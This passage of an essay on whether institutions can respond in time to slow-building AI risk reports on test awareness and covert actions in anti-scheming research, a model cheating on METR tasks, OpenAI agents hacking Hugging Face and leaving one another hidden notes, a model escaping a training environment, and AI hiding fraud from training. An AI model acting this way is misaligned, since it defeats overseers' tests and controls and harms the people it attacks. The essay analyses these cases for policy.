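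*Social Dilemmas are Only Part of the Story to Explain Overharvesting* reports a similar result from an experiment in which people harvested a simulated resource either alone or with a partner. Most of those working alone did not come close to the best strategy, partly because some understood the instructions less well than others, which is less relevant here than misjudging a delay.

A fish stock 15% below its best level is wasteful but not catastrophic. Moxnes's fishers made expensive mistakes, but on average they kept most of their fish. His result is more relevant to hazards that leave little room for error and to investments that are as hard to undo as a fleet of boats. Groups have further trouble when the rewards of restraint arrive late, but even a single owner may make such mistakes.

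### The pace of AI and the timetable of a law

The best-known measurements of how fast AI is improving come from METR, a research organization that tests AI models. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon is not a measure of how long the model can work on its own. METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

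The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures something similar for cyberattack and defence tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer models then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI does not know whether they are part of a new, faster trend. The table applies the formula above to each of these doubling times.

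| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth during a 24-month response |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | about 13 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | about 48 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | about 300 times |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 8 times |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | about 34 times |

The right-hand column varies widely because small differences in doubling time compound. METR's 95% confidence interval for the period since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which alone allows for growth of 23 to 114 times. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, and was 165 days for the same period with METR's older set. Published figures for software tasks also differ. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes to METR a doubling time of about 4.2 months since late 2024.

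The evidence is weakest for long tasks. METR's set contains 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but the human time for 26 of them is only an estimate. A METR progress report of February 2026 described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It adds that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are much tidier than real work, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of an employee's work.

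The European Union's AI Act gives some idea of how long a legal response can take. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The strictest duties, which cover high-risk uses such as hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

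The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring will therefore begin more than six and a half years after the proposal. On METR's slowest trend, the time horizon would have grown about 70-fold between the proposal and the Act's entry into force. During the 16-month postponement, it would grow a further 16-fold if it doubles every 4 months, or about 5-fold if it doubles every 7.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the EU, because the Commission proposed the Act before most of the harms it covers had appeared. The slow negotiations also gave lawmakers time to add specific rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Legislatures can act faster, as the EU did when it delayed the duties about eight months after the Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025. Enacting them had taken more than three years, though a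 short amendment is easier to pass than a whole new law.

More fundamentally, the comparison measures the wrong speed for some risks. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing influence as institutions adopt AI, so the relevant doubling time is that of adoption. If the share of important work that institutions hand to AI doubled every two years, it would grow about tenfold between the proposal and December 2027, a large increase but far smaller than the capability figures suggest. Capability is probably the better guide for cyberattacks, which don't depend on slow adoption.

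### Why the signals may mislead

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly, while good evidence about its risks arrives slowly. If governments act early, they may impose rules that are useless or harmful and hard to remove. Waiting for firm evidence may leave society unprepared when the harm comes.

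Waiting for proof adds a term to the timing condition, which becomes F + W + R < T, where W is the time people spend gathering evidence after the first signs appear. Suppose harm becomes visible after 12 months, the response takes 24, and the point of no return comes at month 40. Officials then have less than 4 months for further study. A two-year investigation would end at month 36, leaving only 4 months for a response that takes 24. In practice officials don't know T, so they can't tell whether waiting is prudent or will make the response too late. Waiting for more evidence therefore carries its own risk when the cause is growing quickly. That risk doesn't always justify acting at the first sign, since most alarming signs do not lead to catastrophe and early rules have drawbacks.

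More evidence would also help less if the models behaved well only during tests. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly until they ended. Volkswagen's engineers designed it to do this, but similar behavior can emerge in AI models from training without anyone intending it.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. These actions became much rarer in tests, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions fell when the researchers made the models more aware of being tested and rose when they made them less aware. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that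 part of the apparent improvement came from models recognizing the test. The *International AI Safety Report* says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes it harder to test them reliably before release.

Cheating can distort the results in either direction. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to cheat on some of the tasks. If METR counted those attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. If it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. If it left them out, the horizon was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The test revealed that the model cheats, but it did not establish whether the model's horizon was closer to a day and a half of human work or to several weeks.

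A falsely reassuring test is worse for the premise of early signs than an ordinary delay, because people may stop looking for a problem that a late warning would at least have revealed. The feedback delay then lasts until the harm appears in real use.

### Whether frequent releases shorten the delay

Optimists reasonably reply that developers release new models every few months and each release is a chance to find out what is going wrong, whereas climate scientists had to wait decades for comparable feedback. METR added eight models to its published time horizons between the start of February and early May 2026, and says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

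Sometimes the response is just as quick. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users complained that it had become far too flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Both F and R were tiny, so harm had no time to build up. If most harms from AI are like this, frequent releases make a slow-building catastrophe considerably less likely.

The reply is weaker for harms that take years to build up than for those that users notice in a single conversation. If students stop training as accountants, firms may not feel the shortage for three years, however often developers release new models. With a release every four months, nine models will have come out by then, and it will be hard to say which, if any, was responsible. Frequent releases can even make slow effects harder to see, because nobody uses one model for long enough to observe them. Kulveit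 and colleagues would add that the social feedback that once corrected such trends may be weakening.

Frequent releases may also bring the point of no return closer if they speed up progress or adoption. Suppose that under a slow schedule harm becomes visible after 12 months, the response takes another 24, and the point of no return comes at 60 months. The response is then complete 24 months before the point of no return. Under a fast schedule, harm becomes visible after 4 months, but the point of no return comes at 24 months. The response still takes 24 months, so it is complete 4 months too late.

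## Whether warnings about AI lead to action

Any response time includes a period when people know about a problem but do nothing. In November 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this period would be short for AI. He thought that many stories of AI catastrophe depended on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity", meaning that governments either miss the danger until it is too late or barely respond to it.

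Barnett's evidence came mostly from 2023. President Joe Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety, and the British government was hosting an international summit. Leading AI scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction from AI, others had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models, and Congress had held a hearing. Barnett stressed that AI had done little harm and had hardly affected the economy, so people were reacting to harm they expected.

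He expected rules to get stricter as AI became more capable. He saw a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He worried more about careless legislation than about inaction. In 1998, for example, Congress made it illegal to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people whose copying didn't infringe copyright.

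Some readers agreed strongly, and one added that AI safety had avoided the usual harms of becoming a political issue, at least for now. The main critic accepted that governments were paying attention but thought they were doing far too little. Nobody at the British summit had been willing to consider a moratorium, and the critic estimated that society was tolerating a risk of catastrophe from AI at least a thousand times higher than it would accept from nuclear power. Barnett had accepted that ordinary regulation might fail if the technical problem was hard enough, but he saw no strong evidence that it was. The critic thought catastrophe was the default outcome and wanted evidence that it wasn't. More government activity would not settle their disagreement, which was about how much was needed.

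Only some of Barnett's evidence has held up. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The revocation mainly undermines the assumption that rules would only get stricter, since a president can cancel an executive order by signing another. The major developers also never adopted the pause that the open letter called for. The institute that Britain set up around the summit still exists as the AI Security Institute, and it produced the estimates of cyber capability given earlier. Barnett's forecast also has until 2035 to come true.

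### How a warning shot could work

People who doubt that forecasts are enough to prompt action often hope that a frightening accident will be. But people would have to notice the accident, attribute it to the right cause, conclude that it is a sign of something worse to come, and respond with a measure that fits the danger. If each step has an 80% chance of going well when the earlier ones have, an accident leads to a fitting response only 41% of the time. With three such accidents, the chance that at least one does so would be 79% if their outcomes were independent. They probably aren't, because a legislature too divided to respond to one accident may well be too divided to respond to the next.

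An incident inside a company can go unnoticed, or the company can keep it quiet. Incidents are also hard to attribute to AI because AI systems often do things that people also do, so the victim of a cyberattack will naturally suspect a criminal.

People may also know exactly what happened and still not expect it to get worse. In a forecast of the coming decades, Marius Hobbhahn imagined that an AI-designed virus would kill about a thousand people and that the public would forget it as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert found this implausible. People understand oil spills and don't expect each one to be worse than the last, but they would worry more about harm from a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year.

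Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI. Besides warning people of a fire, an alarm lets them leave the building without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no event to do this for AI. If he is right, many officials could be privately worried while each waits for the others to speak first.

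Even a warning that everyone takes seriously can lead to the wrong response. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on October 4, 1957, Congress passed a law within a year that put large sums into American education. The warning prompted action, but the result was a faster race with the Soviet Union. An AI incident could likewise convince a government that it must get ahead of its rivals.

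Accidents also teach engineers what to fix, which may matter more than the political effect. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers worked out what had gone wrong, and six of the seven Apollo missions later sent to land on the Moon landed there. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with AI to argue for preparing early.

### Whether preventing small accidents could backfire

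If accidents persuade people to act, preventing the small ones might make a final catastrophe more likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raised this possibility in *AI Survival Stories*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply in the same journal, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred summarize the argument: safety work reduces the number and severity of accidents, so the public becomes complacent and a ban on dangerous research becomes less likely. On this argument, it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

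A hypothetical example shows when this would be true. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without a ban and zero with one, and that small accidents raise the chance of a ban from 10% to 30%. The accidents then lower the overall risk from 18% to 14%. Preventing them would increase the risk unless the same safety work also reduced the chance of catastrophe without a ban to below about 15.6%. The safety work might well do that, since people who learn to prevent minor accidents often learn something about preventing major ones.

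Sterri and Skjelbred find the argument for letting AI accidents build pressure for a ban intuitively appealing, but they reject the strategy. They doubt that it would work, or that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. Companies could describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one might leave nobody able to respond. There may also be no accidents to use if dangerous systems behave well until they are powerful enough to stop pretending. Their paper therefore doesn't establish that preventing small accidents is a mistake. They propose instead that pressure for a ban could come from the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI.

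### COVID-19 as a rehearsal

Victoria Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) used the pandemic to test the idea that gradual progress in AI would be safer than a sudden leap. Gradual progress should let people learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, thought governments had failed at all three with COVID-19. They had not applied the lessons of SARS, an earlier coronavirus. Many wasted February 2020 instead of stocking up on protective equipment and tests. As late as March, some articles still said the disease was no worse than flu. She concluded that, without more competent institutions, gradual progress might not be much safer, though she called the post "fairly speculative".

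Rohin Shah, who reviewed the post in a newsletter on AI safety, replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March. That was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a problem that took years to develop. The growth formula from the previous section supports him. If infections double every five days, a two-month delay makes an outbreak about 4,000 times larger. If an AI capability doubles every four months, the same delay increases it by a factor of only 1.4.

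Shah's other objections were less successful. He suggested that COVID-19 had posed many new problems, but accepted that his point was weakened when another commenter pointed to failures on old, well-understood ones. He also said that people can prevent dangerous AI systems from being built but can only respond to a new disease. Krakovna answered that governments can also make pandemics less likely, by reducing contact with wild animals and improving laboratory security.

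Barnett thought that the pandemic was more like a sudden leap in AI, because the virus came out of nowhere and its danger was hard to see without careful statistics, whereas advanced AI would be as obvious as cars are to anyone who goes outside. Others replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola were earlier warnings that a pandemic was possible. Krakovna agreed that the crisis of early 2020 was a better guide to AI progress over months, and that the poor preparation in the years before was a better guide to slow progress.

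That distinction weakens the case for optimism about slow-building risks. Governments changed daily life within weeks once people were dying, but they had done much less in the preceding decades, when preparing would have been cheap and nobody was forcing them to. Experience didn't fully solve the problem either. Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant partly because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas, and both Britain and Canada responded to Omicron with travel bans when it was already spreading at home.

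### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Some of its agents, AI systems that take long series of actions with little supervision, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. According to OpenAI, they were trying to solve the test's tasks.

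OpenAI says its agents compromised Hugging Face's main systems between July 11 and 13, but Hugging Face's later analysis, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, dates the hacking to July 9 through 13. The table counts from July 11.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since July 11 |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible | 5 |
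| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity by its agents | 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company | 9 |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| July 23 | Two members of the House introduce a bill | 12 |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | 38 |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back | 48 |
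| September 9 | A Senate subcommittee writes to OpenAI | 60 |
| September 29 | Six technology executives sign a voluntary accord with Trump | 80 |
| December 4 | Congress has still not agreed on a federal law | 146 |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until six days after the attack was over. OpenAI had also missed an earlier sign. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI staff later said the agents had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that employees didn't know about.

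Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI identified itself as the source five days after Hugging Face went public. OpenAI could trace the attack because it had records of what its agents had done. Attribution is harder when no developer comes forward. In September, the research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

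Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, which KTVU lists in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said a review of 141,000 test runs had found that its model Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta disclosed an incident on August 5. On September 18, Google said its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, at least 110 days earlier. It disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked. The nine days it took Hugging Face to learn the truth are therefore probably a poor guide to how quickly companies generally find or disclose such incidents.

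### How the developers responded

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls and held back some larger ones for longer. It announced better isolation of test environments and closer monitoring, which it expected to add an average of 20% to the computing cost of some parts of training. In July, eight days had passed before anyone noticed the worrying activity. Under the new rules, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must stop the run.

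It is less clear how much of this was a response to the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new safeguards both to the incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might cross the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber risk, at which its policy already required a pause. The company told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. But its later account, *Path to Astra*, says that it paused training after the incident to strengthen its training systems. The break-in probably made the response faster and broader, even if OpenAI would have done some of it anyway.

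The new controls didn't prevent another escape. On September 20, 33 days after OpenAI announced them, an internal model escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By September 25, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. That day it also disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

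Anthropic responded later than OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. About two weeks later it had paused some training too, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model in November, but said no incident had prompted that decision.

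Optimists can fairly point out that two rival companies, both preparing to go public, stopped profitable work though no law required it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI later said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Forecasters with sleepwalk bias would leave out this kind of response.

The first pause was small, however. OpenAI stopped only some of its training, and even stopping all progress for two weeks would delay capabilities by less than a sixth of a doubling, based on METR's fastest estimate of one doubling every 89 days. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The pauses show that developers will spend weeks fixing a specific fault when it embarrasses them in public, but nothing in 2026 tested whether they would stop for a year over a danger they could not fix.

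### How governments responded

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in the House two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

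But the bill may not cover the kind of incident that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in started inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawmakers had noticed the incident, knew who was responsible and took it as a sign of worse to come, yet they wrote a measure that fitted it poorly. They can amend the bill, but it was still in committee on November 26, 126 days after its introduction.

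In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relays a report that senators from both parties were separately working on a safety bill, largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears about AI. If the report is right, one researcher's public resignation may have influenced these senators more than the break-in did.

The White House preferred voluntary measures, and the September accord relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping also agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. This response, like the reaction to Sputnik, gives the race more urgency than the danger.

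The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both chambers, and many of them want binding rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new cross-party caucus in the House plans to investigate AI incidents quickly, and that one of the main frontier AI bills is being rewritten to expand incident reporting. But there was no clear consensus on December 4 about what a final law should contain, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump could also veto any bill that passes. With 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, Democrats would need up to 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override him if every member voted.

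Critics are right that no binding federal law has followed, but it is too early to conclude much from this. December 4 was only 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The education law Congress passed in response to Sputnik was signed 333 days after the launch, and it provided funding rather than restricting a powerful industry. A similar pace would bring an AI law in June 2027. Several states have meanwhile passed their own AI laws. If the new Congress also ends without a federal law, despite the incidents and strong public concern, the critics will have a considerably better case.

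Schubert's disagreement with Hobbhahn is easier to judge. Although the break-in killed nobody, the public did not forget it and similar incidents the way it forgets an oil spill, and politicians were still responding to them more than four months later.

### Warnings without an incident

The events of 2026 were unusually clear warnings. The Hugging Face break-in had a date, a victim that noticed it, and a developer that could identify its own agents. If people gradually lose influence as institutions come to depend on AI, there may be no single day when anyone discovers it.

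Sterri and Skjelbred's own proposal runs into this difficulty, because they want workers' anger to bring about a ban but think it will do so only if AI takes jobs quickly. When jobs disappear gradually, some people find new work, governments offer small concessions, and those left behind may blame themselves for not learning the right skills. They suggest that supporting faster automation could help in the short run, though they admit that this is ethically dubious and might lead to authoritarian government instead of a ban.

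The midterm elections offer some evidence against this. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Concern about data centers' use of energy and water had grown without any single disaster. But data centers are large and visible, and people who live near one can see how it might harm them.

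## What decision-makers themselves stand to lose

Developers of advanced AI seem to have a much stronger reason to worry about it than the neighbors of a data center do. A factory owner can poison a river and live upstream, but a developer whose AI caused human extinction would die with everyone else. If people gradually lost control to AI instead, the developer's executives would lose it too. On this view, AI should be easier to deal with than pollution, because the people who caused the disaster would also suffer from it.

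This is probably the most persuasive form of the shared-stake premise. But a share in the disaster restrains someone only if their expected loss outweighs what they gain by going ahead.

### How far personal exposure restrains people

An actor that considers only its own interests goes ahead if

G > (1 − r) × Δp × L

G is the actor's gain, r is replacement, Δp is how much the action raises the chance of catastrophe, and L is the actor's own loss if the catastrophe happens. The factor (1 − r) is there because holding back prevents nothing if a rival takes the same risk anyway.

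Using the formula requires a price for the actor's life. Economists estimate it from the extra pay people accept for small risks of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job that kills one in 10,000 of them annually, they value their lives at $10 million in this sense.

Suppose an executive who values their own life at L = $10 million makes a decision that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction, and no rival would take the same risk. The expected cost to the executive is $10,000, so a selfish executive would accept the risk for a $20,000 bonus. If everyone values their own life at the same amount, the expected cost to all 8 billion people is $80 trillion.

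If the executive stands to gain $1 million, personal exposure deters them only if Δp is above 10%. If r is 0.9, it never deters them, because even a certain catastrophe would cost them $1 million, the same as the gain.

That last result is absurd if taken literally, since hardly anyone would accept certain death for any amount of money they couldn't live to spend. This way of valuing lives works only for small risks. As the risk grows, people demand disproportionately more money to accept it and eventually refuse altogether. The $10,000 figure is therefore reasonable, but the 10% threshold is probably too high. Still, people's own exposure does little to restrain them when the added risk is small, and even less when they expect a rival to replace them.

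A slow-building risk gives people more time to react, but it makes this problem worse because the people now in charge have less to fear for themselves. If the harm would come in 30 years and the executive has a 30% chance of living that long, the personal cost falls from $10,000 to $3,000.

Most people are not that selfish. An executive who valued the lives of 150 friends and relatives at a tenth of their own would have an L of $160 million, and would give up the $1 million gain once Δp passed about 0.6%. Valuing every stranger's life at $1,000 would add $8 trillion to L, so a 0.1% risk would mean an expected loss of $8 billion. Even slight concern for strangers would stop almost anyone who multiplied it by 8 billion, but people generally don't, because a billion deaths doesn't feel a thousand times worse than a million.

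### Two people who don't want humanity to end

*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written primarily by Katja Grace, argues that knowing about an existential risk probably wouldn't reliably remove the economic incentive to use the AI systems that cause it, even for people with ordinary values.

In one of her examples, someone needs legal help and can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The client believes that the AI has bad goals and that giving resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity. The client cares about this, but one case hardly contributes to it, so the client hires the AI and saves $9,900.

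Suppose, for illustration, that a million clients choose the AI lawyer and together add 0.1% to the chance of extinction. Each client then adds one in a billion to that chance. On the earlier valuation, this added risk costs the client one cent and humanity as a whole $80 million. A client who was a thousand times more afraid of dying would put their own cost at $10 and would still hire the AI.

In Grace's other example, someone can either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. They believe that models become an existential threat at some scale, and they give this one a 1% chance of having reached that scale. They value humanity's future highly, but not ten times as much as their career, so a 1% chance of losing that future matters to them less than a tenth of their career. They would lose more than that by calling off the project, so they deploy the model. Someone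 who valued humanity's future at a thousand careers would call it off.

The client's example is more relevant to slow-building risk because it doesn't require anyone with unusual power or ambition. AI Impacts adds that the harm may arrive decades after the decisions that cause it, and that many people say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity survives in the long run. Replacement also affects clients. If they all expect that enough other people will use dangerous systems for humanity to be ruined anyway, each has a reason to use one, even those who would have refused if the choice had been theirs alone.

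### Whether developers bear the risks they create

In his essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Nate Sharpe blamed the race to AGI partly on a coordination problem. Developers might privately agree that racing without good safeguards is madness, he wrote, but none wants to urge caution while the others surge ahead. Matthew Barnett, who had been optimistic about governments' response to warnings, disagreed in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum.

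Barnett's main point was that developers share the risk of extinction, unlike a factory that dumps its waste on outsiders. He added that everyone would share the main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, whichever company succeeded first. Founders and staff also own shares that a catastrophe would make worthless. He therefore thought that developers' private calculations already included much of what mattered to society. He attributed any apparent racing to developers' disagreement about the size of the risks and benefits, a problem he called "epistemic, not game-theoretic".

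He drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones in which a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses on behalf of everyone, weighs faster growth against a chance of extinction. Such a model can show that society might sensibly accept some risk for the sake of growth. It can't show that competing companies would accept the same amount, because it has only one decision-maker.

Barnett was right to count the benefits as well as the harms. A developer with no rivals that received 1% of its product's benefits and bore 1% of the harm would make the same choice as society. But the two shares can be very different. An executive with a billion-dollar stake gets far more than one eight-billionth of the benefits and still has only one life to lose. Rivals make the difference larger. If a rival would soon deliver the same medical breakthroughs, a developer that holds back loses the profits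 without delaying the breakthroughs much.

The shares that founders and staff own are also a weaker safeguard than they seem, because a successful race would make them more valuable. In a disaster short of extinction, a company can't lose more than it has. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this the judgment-proof problem and gives it as one reason leading AI companies underinvest in safety. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm to society is $200 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend $50 billion to remove the risk. The same post proposes making the leading companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for, which would also give each a stake in how careful its rivals are.

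Another participant in the forum discussion replied that a developer facing competition considers only the risk it adds beyond that from its competitors. A slight lead can bring a company huge profits instead of bankruptcy, and give a state more power. The commenter didn't want to ban AI forever and didn't think most developers did either. But company leaders who expected to build AGI would want to spend an extra year or two on testing and safety engineering if they had no competitors, so the dispute was mostly about speed.

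Barnett then accepted that competition speeds up progress and might lead companies to take more risk, but he still doubted that society should want a meaningfully slower pace. He thought some policies, such as tariffs and export controls, also slow AI too much, because everyone shares the cost while politicians take the credit. He suggested checking whether developers lobbied for slower progress internationally. The remaining disagreement was about the size of the distortion, which his argument about shared extinction can't settle because the distortion depends on G and r as well as L.

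### Counting only the increment

How much a developer's restraint achieves depends on r, which is hard to estimate. A commenter on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* pointed out that if one country paused, its rival might pause too, or might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has studied AI races, saw some truth in the point about copying but expected the rival to catch up anyway. If the commenter is right, r is well below 1 for a leading country, and its restraint would make a real difference.

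A developer may also think that holding back would increase the risk. Suppose it puts the risk from its own project at 1%, the risk from a less careful rival's at 2%, and the chance that the rival takes its place at 90%. Holding back seems to lead to a 1.8% risk, so going ahead looks like the safer choice. But this comparison holds only if the rival stays out when the developer goes first. If both build, the developer has added to the danger. The rival may also believe that it is the more careful of the two.

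Some companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of those policies, describes provisions that let a company weaken its protections if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The rationale is that this would not meaningfully increase total risk. This argument makes some sense for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who can already use the competitor's model gains little from a second one.

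According to the analysis, the total could rise anyway for several reasons. A company can't easily measure what a competitor's model can do or be confident that the competitor's protections are weaker, so it may relax its own by mistake. Accidents also differ from misuse. For example, if two companies each serve a million patients, harmful health advice from one company's model doesn't make bad advice from the other's harmless. If several companies have such provisions, one company's mistaken judgement could also give the next a reason to relax its protections.

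### A polluting factory or a bad employee

A commenter in another online discussion of AI risk compared using a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its users don't want, to having a bad employee, using shoddy accounting or taking shortcuts in engineering. Companies spend money to avoid these problems because they suffer the consequences themselves. The commenter accepted that climate change is harder to deal with because almost all the harm from emissions falls on people other than the emitters. On this view, businesses would act once misaligned AI hurt their profits, though the commenter was unsure how much of the harm would fall on them.

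The comparison works best for an AI that embezzles from its employer. It is less reassuring for a sales system that earns the company more money by misleading customers. People also don't always pay for safety when they are the ones at risk. Ford once offered seat belts as a $27 option, and only 2% of buyers took it.

Someone who replied to the commenter argued that if a company punishes an AI in training whenever it catches it committing fraud, the AI may become honest or may only learn to hide the fraud. The company's accounts would look the same either way. Regulators might then require the same training everywhere, visible failures would fall, and businesses would give AI control of more of the economy until it could do catastrophic damage. They compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where a prescription solves the patient's immediate problem while resistance builds up elsewhere.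 They acknowledged that this scenario requires hiding misbehavior to be easier for an AI than giving it up.

The bad-employee comparison also leaves out a large part of slow-building risk. In the earlier accounting firm example, the AI does the staff's work well and cheaply. The managers have no bad employee to dismiss, because the harm comes from millions of people losing their economic leverage when AI systems do what employers want.

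### A race in which everyone shares the disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled a race in which no team can escape a disaster it causes. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down.

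The winning team's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. If the AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, but a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e = 1. Although "enmity" suggests hatred, lost profits or fear of what a rival would do with the AI could have the same effect on the payoffs.

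The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Giving up all precautions raises a team's score by 1, so if μ is 0.5, a reckless team can overtake any completely safe one. If μ is 10, recklessness rarely makes up for a lack of skill.

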